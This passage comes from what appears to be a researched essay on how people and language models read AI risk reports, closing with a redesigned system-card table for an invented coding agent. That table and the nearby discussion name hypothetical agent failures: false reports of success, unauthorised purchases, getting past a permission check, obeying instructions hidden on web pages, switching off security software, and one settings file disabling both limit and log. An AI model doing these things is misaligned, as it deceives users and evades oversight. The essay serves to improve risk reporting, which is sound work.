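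Participants did not get better at judging the AI over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, since they saw how confident the AI was but never learned which predictions were right. A programmer who uses a coding agent for a month gets much better information about how often it fails, at least for failures as obvious as missing files.

People who trusted a prediction more also thought it more accurate, with a correlation of 0.87. Researchers still can't assume that a trust rating works as an estimate of failure, because participants gave both ratings on similar sliders for the same prediction, and the stakes, which also affect trust, never varied. The limitation notice also affected answers to the general questionnaire differently from the case-by-case ratings, so even two measures of trust may not agree.

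### Disclaimers

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested short disclaimers on 52 people, most of them highly educated. They gave 378 sets of ratings to paragraphs about finance, health and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. The table gives participants' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how much the disclaimer influenced them.

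| Disclaimer | Reported influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small type at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold type at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

The differences between positions were not statistically significant. The 3.12 means that people reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there. They may have been thinking of the disclaimers on other paragraphs, since each person saw about ten. Whatever the reason, people's own reports of what influenced them are poor evidence here.

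Todkar also asked how far people trusted each paragraph and how likely it was to be correct, which is close to asking about the chance of failure. The average ratings were 3.94 and 4.04 out of 5. The paper compares these ratings by subject and by the use of persuasive language, but not by whether a disclaimer was present, so it can't show whether or how the disclaimers affected trust.

Todkar proposes that admitting possible error can make an AI system seem more trustworthy. This is plausible, and one participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. There is much weaker evidence for a second proposal, that people no longer notice warnings at the top of a page. For the AI paragraphs, reported influence was 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer, and the groups were small.

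### Redesigned risk reports

Two research teams tested new ways to organise risk information. Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, a program that collects risks from the model cards of similar models and from records of real incidents, sorts them by use, and suggests ways to reduce them. They first had 50 developers read either an ordinary model card or a RiskRAG report, then write to a manager for permission to use an AI model in hiring. The developers then rated both documents.

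The developers gave RiskRAG 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the ordinary card, and 74% preferred it. The coverage rating is a judgment about how much the list leaves out. Readers who think a report covers nearly everything have reason to expect few "other" failures. A fuller report could therefore make readers less cautious about whatever it still omits, but the researchers did not ask about this.

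In the main study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar AI models for a task (for example, transcribing speech for subtitles). They then read the risk information for both models and could change their choice. Each person did this once with ordinary model cards and once with RiskRAG reports.

Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading the risk information. The drop was larger with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically clear. At the same stage, participants also read about a real incident, such as a transcription model inventing violent language during pauses in speech. The incident alone could have lowered their confidence, whichever document they read.

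The format made little difference to how many people changed their choice. Among developers, 82% (about 31 people) changed it with RiskRAG and 76% (about 29) with the ordinary cards. Among designers, the figures were 70% (28 people) and 62% (25). The models were deliberately similar in quality, so changing one's choice was neither a mistake nor an improvement.

RiskRAG did help developers and designers explain their choices. Three of the researchers scored the explanations, partly by counting the risks people mentioned. People who have just read more risks can be expected to mention more, so this shows that they used the list, but not that they thought failure was more likely.

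One developer thought that an ordinary model card was "actually hiding information about its risks". Readers of AI documents can evidently treat vagueness as a warning, though this developer could also compare the card with a more detailed report.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short, visual card with a full report on the same AI system. The participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. They wrote an email for or against a supermarket system, either a checkout that recognises faces or a camera that reads number plates. Two researchers scored the emails out of 5 without knowing which document each person had used.

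| Readers | Email score with report | Email score with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 58% |
| General public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 70% |

People also finished faster with the card. The full report covered the same matters at greater length, and participants had to decide whether to support the system, so the experiment could have tested whether a longer description of the same risks makes them seem more likely. But the five things Bogucka and colleagues measured did not include the share of participants who opposed the system, and they did not ask participants how likely they thought harm was. How well an email is argued doesn't show whether its writer overestimated or underestimated the danger.

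Some readers were suspicious of the card because it was short. One developer felt that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Bracamonte and others, in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Those readers may have suspected an omission, or taken a longer document as a sign of a more careful developer.

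### Which estimates the studies measured

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) provides the only direct ratings of how likely named failures are, one of the four measures separated in the coding-agent example. Participants read scenarios about generative AI and rated how likely the failures were in a similar real situation. They considered most of the failures likely, especially those in how people use AI. Everyone who read about undisclosed or unwelcome use rated it "very likely", but only one person gave that rating to an AI system's failure to follow the norms of its setting.

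Participants also suggested failures themselves. They most often named problems in how developers build and evaluate AI, but rated other failures as more likely. If people judged likelihood only by what came to mind first, they should have rated the development and evaluation problems highest. News coverage of misuse may have raised the ratings for use-related failures, and the choice of scenarios may also explain part of the mismatch. No comparison group rated the risks without reading about particular failures, so the ratings can't show whether naming a failure made it seem more likely.

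| Study | What differed between documents or scenarios | Estimate measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Risk cards or a disclaimer | Trust |
| Ventura and colleagues | Examples and a limitation notice | Trust, and the chance of any failure (as accuracy) |
| Todkar | Presence and position of a disclaimer | Trust, and the chance of any failure (in words) |
| Rao and colleagues | Model card or RiskRAG report | None of the four |
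| Bogucka and colleagues | Short card or full report | None of the four |
| *What People See (and Miss)* | The failure in the scenario | Chance of a named failure (in words) |

None of these studies asked people to estimate a failure's share of all failures, as the car experiment did. Two asked for the chance of any failure, but neither varied a list of failures, apart from the single limitation that Ventura and colleagues disclosed. The studies in the table therefore don't show whether readers of AI documents neglect unlisted failures as much as the students and mechanics did.

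A small change to the health-chatbot experiment would produce much better evidence. Researchers could give one group cards for eight risks and another group cards for only four of those. They could then ask both groups how many of 100 replies to medical questions would have a serious error, and how many would have an error of a kind not on the cards. Both groups would do the card exercise, and researchers could compare their estimates with a sample of real replies.

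### When the reader is a language model

Someone without time to read a 186-page risk report may ask a chatbot to summarise it. Developers also use language models to search for failures, as Anthropic did with its transcripts. If the model gives inconsistent probabilities or misses omissions, people who rely on it may repeat its mistakes.

Language models can give different probabilities for the same event when the wording changes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, which answered each question in a separate chat. The model put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 at 3%. Asked instead whether the death toll would "reach four figures", it answered 10%. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would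 not, a total of 123%. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate inconsistent answers, so we can't tell from them how often models give such answers.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests additivity more systematically. The researchers asked two models, in separate questions, whether each of three labels applied to an item. Exactly one label applied, so the three probabilities should have totalled 100%. For Jev, a "typed-decision" model that can answer yes-or-no questions or choose from a list, the total averaged 114% and exceeded 100% on 159 of 160 items. For Qwen3.8-27B, the total averaged 71% and fell below 100% on 132 items.

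Jev's answers resemble those of the Tel Aviv physicians, whose separate estimates for four outcomes totalled 164%. Like people, Jev was also more consistent when there were two possibilities than when there were three, and its probability for "A or B" was lower than the sum of its separate probabilities for A and B. Support theory predicts this pattern but not Qwen's low total, so we can't assume that a language model will share the human bias or even err in the same direction.

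Random error could also explain totals like Jev's. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 and other older models had patterns of inconsistency similar to people's, and considered a theory that attributes these to noise. In a simple version, a judge misreads each piece of evidence with probability d, so that a "yes" counts as a "no" or the reverse:

judged probability = P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d

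Here P is the probability that the evidence supports. For n possibilities, the judged probabilities add up to 1 + d × (n − 2). With two possibilities the errors cancel out, and with three possibilities, d = 0.14 gives Jev's total of 114%. If a model with the same d judged the coding agent's five kinds of failure separately, its estimates would rise from 35% to 39% for deleted data and from 8% to 20% for "other", and would total 142%. Estimates for rare failures would rise most. This is only an illustration, since nobody has given Jev a system card.

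The format of the question matters too. When Jev chose among the three labels in a single question, its probabilities always added up to 100%. Even after the researchers scaled down its separate answers to the same total, the two sets of probabilities differed by about 10 percentage points.

Telling a model to watch for biases may not help much. *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025) tested one of OpenAI's GPT models on ten medical cases, with and without a warning to keep cognitive biases in mind. With the warning, the model's answers were 50% longer and mentioned cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. A reader could easily mistake the frequent mentions of bias for evidence that the model had avoided it.

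Ratings in words pose a different problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign numbers to everyday probability words much as people do. This is useful in ordinary conversation, but a model that gives "unlikely" its everyday meaning in a developer's statement about catastrophe could suggest a far higher probability than the developer intended.

Language models also have trouble noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether they could identify what someone had removed from a text. They performed poorly, especially when less was missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped substantially. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the way models direct attention to parts of the text, since a gap contains nothing to attend to. Models have improved a great deal since that test, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar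 weakness in models that check clinical notes. In one part of that study, a verification panel upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses on a list of possible errors, but only 6.1% of the omissions.

Placeholders can't help someone check a real document, because only a person who already knows what is missing can insert them. A checklist works better. The researchers used an automated search to improve the instructions for the model checking clinical notes, and the best version told the model to look for each item on a list. Someone using a chatbot to read the coding agent's system card could do the same, asking whether the card reports a test for leaked credentials, then a test for false reports of success, and so on, instead of asking what is missing. But the chatbot would only look for tests of failures that somebody had thought to put on the checklist.

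## Which list designs and report formats help?

A fault tree can't give a probability for a failure that nobody put on it, so engineers have developed methods to help teams think of failures they might otherwise miss. AI testers more often start from the tests they already have. For example, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, most of which measure how well a model performs a task. Evaluators who work this way are unlikely to find a failure that nobody has written a test for.

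### Methods that prompt for missing failures

Chemical engineers use hazard and operability studies, in which a team describes what each part of a plant should do and then alters the description using a fixed set of guide words. "More flow" might mean that a tank overfills, and "reverse flow" that a chemical runs back into the wrong tank. A team could do the same for every action of the invented coding agent. The table shows this for one action, deleting temporary files at the end of a task.

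| Guide word | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| No | The agent leaves the files, which contain passwords |
| More | It also deletes files the user needs |
| Part of | It stops halfway |
| As well as | It deletes the files and the record of what it did |
| Other than | It deletes files on a different machine |
| Early | It deletes files that another program is still using |

Most engineers would think of the second failure without help, but probably fewer would think of the fourth. But a guide word can only alter an action the team has written down. If nobody knows that the agent can open accounts on other websites, no guide word will lead the team to ask what happens when it opens too many.

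Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a system's parts instead of its actions. For each part, the team asks how it could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. Because the team usually considers one part at a time, it can miss failures that affect several parts at once. For example, it might accept the risk of a faulty spending limit because the purchase log would reveal any misuse, and the risk of a faulty log because the limit would prevent it. If the agent can edit a settings file that controls both, it can disable them with one change, much as one fire damaged all five cooling systems at Browns Ferry.

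Slovic and colleagues list other things that experts' risk assessments have missed. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems, partly because of poor training and a badly designed control room. Scientists were slow to discover the damage from acid rain, although people had long known that coal mining killed miners. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, so average yearly losses rose. A coding agent's permission check could have a similar effect if users who trust it stop reading what the agent proposes to do. Slovic and colleagues chose these cases as examples, so a team can use them to come up with questions but not to estimate how often such omissions happen.

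*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification* (Emmons, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which managers' experience mattered less to how well they identified risks than people usually presume, while training and the way they searched for information mattered more. Emmons and colleagues wrote an 11-step checklist for aerospace projects, which tells teams to consult the records of similar past projects. They tested it by asking experts for their opinion of it, but did not measure whether teams that used it found more risks.

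No method can guarantee a complete list, which has been a serious objection to very low risk estimates in nuclear safety. In 1976 John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued that reactors were so complicated that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis made a tiny calculated probability meaningless. Suppose the calculated yearly chance of an accident is 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis missed a type of accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 100. The possible omission adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, ten times the calculated figure. More careful work on the listed accidents would hardly change the total.

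Official reviewers in 1978 reached a milder conclusion about the Reactor Safety Study, the main American estimate of the risk of a core melt. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty but could not say by how much. Nuclear analysts now distinguish risks they knowingly left out of a study, such as sabotage, from risks nobody has identified. An author can list the risks left out, but a general warning like the one in the car experiment is unlikely to be enough for the unidentified ones.

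### Does a partial list make the rest harder to recall?

Memory researchers have repeatedly found that people who study a list of words and then see some of them as reminders recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no reminders. A system card that names four failures might therefore make it harder for a reader to think of a fifth. But those experiments used words that people had just memorised, whereas an engineer reading a system card draws on years of general knowledge. One failure may well bring a related one to mind. Researchers could test this directly by asking some engineers to list possible failures before reading the card and others to do so afterwards, then counting how many failures each group named that aren't on the card.

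Even if a partial list makes it harder for readers to think of other failures, they may be better off with it. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015), a review of research on expert judgment, reports that experts and non-experts think of relatively few possibilities unaided and are overconfident that their lists are complete. Suppose an engineer without a list would think of four of the agent's ten possible failures. If the card names five and the engineer can add only one more, the engineer still has six.

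Readers could get the benefit of both by writing their own list before they open the card. Indirect evidence for this comes from groups, where people who first come up with ideas separately produce better and more varied ones than people who brainstorm together. This is partly because group members have to wait their turn and worry about what others will think, problems that someone reading alone doesn't have. Thinking of more failures also seems to help experienced people more than beginners, as it did with the fault trees.

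### Which corrections work?

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class failures of additivity as easy to correct, because people tend to accept the rule once someone explains it. They class three other biases as hard to correct, because these tend to persist even after explanation and training: overlooking possibilities, judging by availability and reacting to how a list is split. Their review recommends ways to reduce each bias, but experiments support only some of the recommendations, and the rest come from professional analysts' practice.

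Scaling estimates so that they total 100% makes them consistent but not necessarily accurate. In an earlier example, a language model's separate estimates for the coding agent's five kinds of failure totalled 142%. Scaling them down to 100% would give 28% for deleted data and 14% for "other", but the correct figures are 35% and 8%.

Splitting a category is a bigger problem for list designers. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30% more failures to a set of car problems when it had two branches instead of one. An increase of that size would raise the figure for deleted data from 35% to about 45%. At the weight of about 0.2 that Ding and Feldman's results imply, the figure would rise only from 32% to 35%.

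Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest asking for estimates in stages. A reader would first estimate deleted data as a whole, then divide that estimate between deleted files and deleted records. If the reader puts a weight of 0.2 on an even split among the five main entries, deleted data gets 32% however many parts it has. Estimating in stages removes the effect of splitting but leaves the estimate 3 points too low. Report writers can't make readers work in stages, but they can print the two parts under a heading that gives their total. No one has tested whether readers would then ignore the number of parts.

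The review also advises against lists in which one entry is far more probable than another. This is sensible for someone eliciting estimates, because dividing probability evenly among the entries distorts estimates of the rarest ones most. But a safety report sometimes has to list a rare, serious failure beside much more common ones, such as an agent leaking a hospital's patient records once in 100,000 tasks. Printing the rare failure's rate can reduce the distortion.

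Entries should otherwise be about equally specific, since support theory predicts that readers will underestimate a vague entry among detailed ones. But extra detail made little difference in the car experiment, so one short line per failure is probably enough, at least for failures that readers already understand.

The review also suggests dividing the same problem in several ways. The coding agent's developer could sort failures by the kind of harm, and again by the stage of the task at which they begin. A team that has listed only deletions and leaks might notice, when it considers the final stage, that the agent could also report success falsely. Splitting probability evenly among the categories would also give different estimates under the two divisions, so a big difference between a reader's answers would show that the categories had influenced them. This advice comes from analysts,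 though, and printing two complete lists in a system card could confuse people.

### Putting a number on "other"

The students and mechanics estimated the catch-all category separately and still underestimated it, so asking readers to do the same is not enough. The report has to include an estimate for that category, or at least the evidence for one.

For the coding agent, "other" could mean two things. The 16 failures under that heading are ones that testers saw but did not name, so the author can simply count them. Kinds of failure that no tester has seen are harder to estimate. One statistical method, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the kinds that have turned up exactly once:

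chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all failures seen

If six of the agent's 200 failures were the only ones of their kind, the next serious failure would have about a 3% chance (6 ÷ 200) of being a new kind. This estimate assumes users give the agent the same sorts of tasks as the testers did. It also leaves out failures the tests can't detect, such as a deletion that nobody notices for a year.

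The developer's record is a useful check, consistent with Emmons and colleagues' advice to consult past projects. Suppose users reported 50 serious failures in earlier versions of the agent, and 10 were of kinds missing from the system card for the version concerned. That would suggest an allowance of 20% for unlisted failures, far more than 3%. With only 50 reports, the true figure could plausibly be from about 11% to 33%.

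Experts asked for such a range often make it too narrow. According to Slovic and colleagues, ranges that people meant to contain the true value 98% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. All seven ranges missed the true height. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%.

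Analysts often ask for the value that an expert thinks has, say, a 5% chance of being exceeded, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite two studies in which experts were less overconfident when the analyst named the value and asked for the probability. So a developer should ask its testers "How likely is it that more than 20% of failures will be of kinds we haven't listed?" and repeat the question for 30% and 40%. Of all the corrections for estimating "other", this one has the best experimental support.

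### Two inserts for the same drug

Printing rates in a report may raise some estimates and lower others. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1980 study by Fischhoff, who gave people one of two package inserts for an oral contraceptive without naming the drug. The manufacturer had written one insert for patients and the other for doctors. The first two rows of the table show readers' estimates, and the last two convert them to a common scale, assuming that the death rate refers to women taking the drug.

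| | Patients' insert | Doctors' insert |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death from blood clots, users compared with non-users | 5.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Overall death rate | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Deaths per 100,000 users | 2.5 | 50 |
| Of these, deaths due to the drug | 2 | 30 |

People who read the patients' insert thought the drug multiplied the risk by a larger factor, but they also thought death was much rarer. On the assumption above, they would expect about 2 deaths from the drug per 100,000 users, while readers of the doctors' insert would expect 30. A researcher who asked only about the relative risk would have concluded that the patients' insert was more alarming.

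Slovic and colleagues think the difference arose because the patients' insert included some typical rates of death and illness, which showed readers that a large relative risk could still be a small absolute one. That seems likely, but the two inserts also differed in other ways. Slovic and colleagues don't give the true rates, so we can't tell which readers' estimates were more accurate.

In *Risk*, his later guide for people involved in risk controversies, Fischhoff recommends giving both the relative and absolute figures. "Double the risk" and "an increase from 1 in a million to 2 in a million" can both be honest descriptions of the same change, but the first sounds much worse. If a new version of the coding agent leaked credentials on 100 tasks in 10,000 instead of 50, the system card should report that leaks had doubled and now affected 1% of tasks.

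Readers also need to know how a small risk builds up with repetition. Fischhoff describes a survey in which students put the chance of a man infecting a woman with HIV at about 10% for one act of unprotected sex and 25% for 100 acts. If the first answer were right and the risks were independent, the second should have been almost 100%. Similarly, a 2% chance of a serious failure per task may sound tolerable, but the chance of at least one serious failure is about 64% for someone who gives the coding agent 50 tasks. In a pilot study, people were more favourable towards seat belts after considering the risk of an accident over a lifetime of driving instead of on a single trip, but the study did not test whether they wore seat belts more.

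Even official wording can leave readers confused. British regulators recommended text for contraceptive leaflets after a 1995 scare about a doubled risk of clots, an increase from about 3 to 6 cases in 20,000 women. A later study tested how well 186 people understood the risk from that text and found that it did not inform them adequately (*Official warnings on thromboembolism risk with oral contraceptives fail to inform users adequately*). Developers should therefore test a system card on readers before publishing it.

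Comparisons can make a rate easier to judge. The "drug facts box", designed by the Dartmouth researchers Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, compares results for people who took a drug with those for people who took a placebo (WNIN, 2014). A system card could similarly show the coding agent's failures beside those of its previous version or of human programmers doing the same tasks.

But a report that gives a number for only one failure may distort estimates of the others. In the study of 40 causes of death, the researchers gave one group the yearly toll from road accidents as a starting point and a second group the toll from electrocution (1,000). Both figures were accurate, but the second group gave lower estimates for most causes, sometimes by a factor of five. If a system card gives a rate only for the agent's rarest failure, readers could underestimate the others.

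### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed standard for AI evaluation reports, sets out 28 criteria for reporting automated tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further one for full credit. Version 1 does not cover red-team exercises or experiments with human participants.

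Several of the criteria require authors to admit gaps:

- The report should mention any major limits on how well a test represents the real danger.
- It should state which scores would count as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability.
- If the developer did not test the model under important alternative conditions, such as with weaker safeguards, the report should say so.
- If there is no comparison with human performance, it should explain why.
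- If the developer withholds sensitive details, it should show them to an independent organisation and include a statement from that organisation.

These criteria apply to the tests in a report, so they can't reveal that the report leaves out a whole danger. A developer could score well by carefully describing one test on chemical weapons, even if it ran none on biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM grades the reporting and not the model, so a report on a dangerous model or a badly designed test can still receive high marks.

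Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers had published all three reports before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were each met, in full or in part, by at least one report. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and naming results that would prove the developer's conclusions wrong.

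A small gap in reporting can matter a lot. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. In the version OpenAI used, each question had one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier one may have been unable to detect the improvement. OpenAI disclosed which version it had used, but few readers could have known how that choice affected the results.

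The European Union's Code of Practice covers more dangers but makes less information public. Developers of general-purpose AI models can choose to follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists its commitments. Developers of the most advanced models promise to follow a structured process to identify systemic risks, write scenarios for each one, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. They must send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market and keep the report up to date, but they promise to publish a summary only "as necessary".

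None of these commitments mentions a public list of risks that the developer left untested, though separate measures detail what the report to the AI Office must contain. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers of these models accept that they will often need the most advanced methods available unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out a risk. The AI Office may therefore learn why a developer tested less for a particular risk when the public does not. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to request information and recall models took effect on 2 August 2026.

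Fischhoff reprints a checklist of 13 questions that an American coalition opposed to pesticides wrote in 1985 for readers of risk analyses. The questions include whether the authors label missing data as missing and whether they admit where they guessed. Readers of a system card could ask these two questions without technical knowledge.

### The coding agent's list, rewritten

The table below applies these ideas to the coding agent. It groups failures by how hard they are to undo, and each failure's status shows whether the developer found it, looked for it without finding it, or never tested for it. The last four rows contain new invented results. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

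| Severity | Failure | Status | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo | Deleted data | Found | 70 in 10,000 tasks (55–88) |
| Hard to undo | Leaked credentials | Found | 50 in 10,000 tasks (37–66) |
| Usually reversible | False reports of success | Found | 40 in 10,000 tasks (29–54) |
| Usually reversible | Unauthorised purchases | Found | 24 in 10,000 tasks (15–36) |
| Mixed | Other kinds seen in tests | Found | 16 in 10,000 tasks (9–26) |
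| | **Any serious failure** | | **200 in 10,000 tasks (173–229)** |
| Hard to undo | Getting past the permission check | Found, method withheld | 3 in 300 attacks (0.2–2.9%) |
| Hard to undo | Obeying instructions hidden on web pages | Tested, not found | 0 in 300 attacks (up to 1%) |
| Hard to undo | Switching off security software | Considered, not tested | Unknown |
| Unknown | Kinds not yet seen | Estimated | At least 3% of serious failures |

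The two rows on attacks come from deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave, so readers shouldn't add them to the total for ordinary tasks. The last row uses "at least" because the developer's record suggested a higher figure than the statistical method did.

Experiments support some of these changes better than others:

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Naming failures instead of leaving them in "other" | Experiments with cars and medical diagnoses |
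| Giving absolute rates | The drug inserts, though the two versions differed in other ways |
| Printing the total beside the separate rates | Reasoned; some people averaged the rates for different fleas even though they had read the total |
| Setting the most serious failures apart | One drug experiment, in which bold red type restored their perceived severity |
| Labelling withheld information | Experiments with doctors' profiles, which measured choices and guessed ratings |
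| Separating "not found" from "not tested" | Reasoned |
| Estimating the kinds not yet seen | Reasoned; the size of the estimate depends on the method |

None of these experiments used an AI report. The format as a whole is also untested, and its parts could interfere with one another. For example, readers may be so alarmed by "Unknown" that they ignore the row above it, or may take a long column of small rates as a sign that the agent is safe.

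The most obvious drawback is length. Ten rows fit on one page, but a developer that listed every failure it had considered might need hundreds, and minor entries can make the serious ones seem milder. The developer could print every severe failure on the first page, whatever its status, and move the minor ones to an appendix, but deciding which failures count as severe would give it another opportunity to hide something. McCaslin and colleagues kept their reporting template to three pages and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria.

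Numbers can also make a report's estimates look more certain than they are. The range of 55 to 88 for deleted data accounts for chance in which tasks failed, but not for testers who missed a deletion or chose unusually easy tasks. Writing "Unknown" for security software is more honest than printing a guess of, say, 5 in 10,000, which readers might mistake for a measurement. If the developer has grounds for a guess, it can print one with a label such as "judgment, no test".

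The status column could help attackers, because "not tested" may show them where to look. More specific entries would help them more. Attackers already know that instructions on a web page can mislead an agent, so a developer reveals little by saying it has not tested for this. Naming the one settings file that controls both the spending limit and the purchase log would help them far more. For an entry that specific, the developer could report the general kind of failure, show the details to an independent organisation as STREAM recommends, and publish them once it has fixed the problem.
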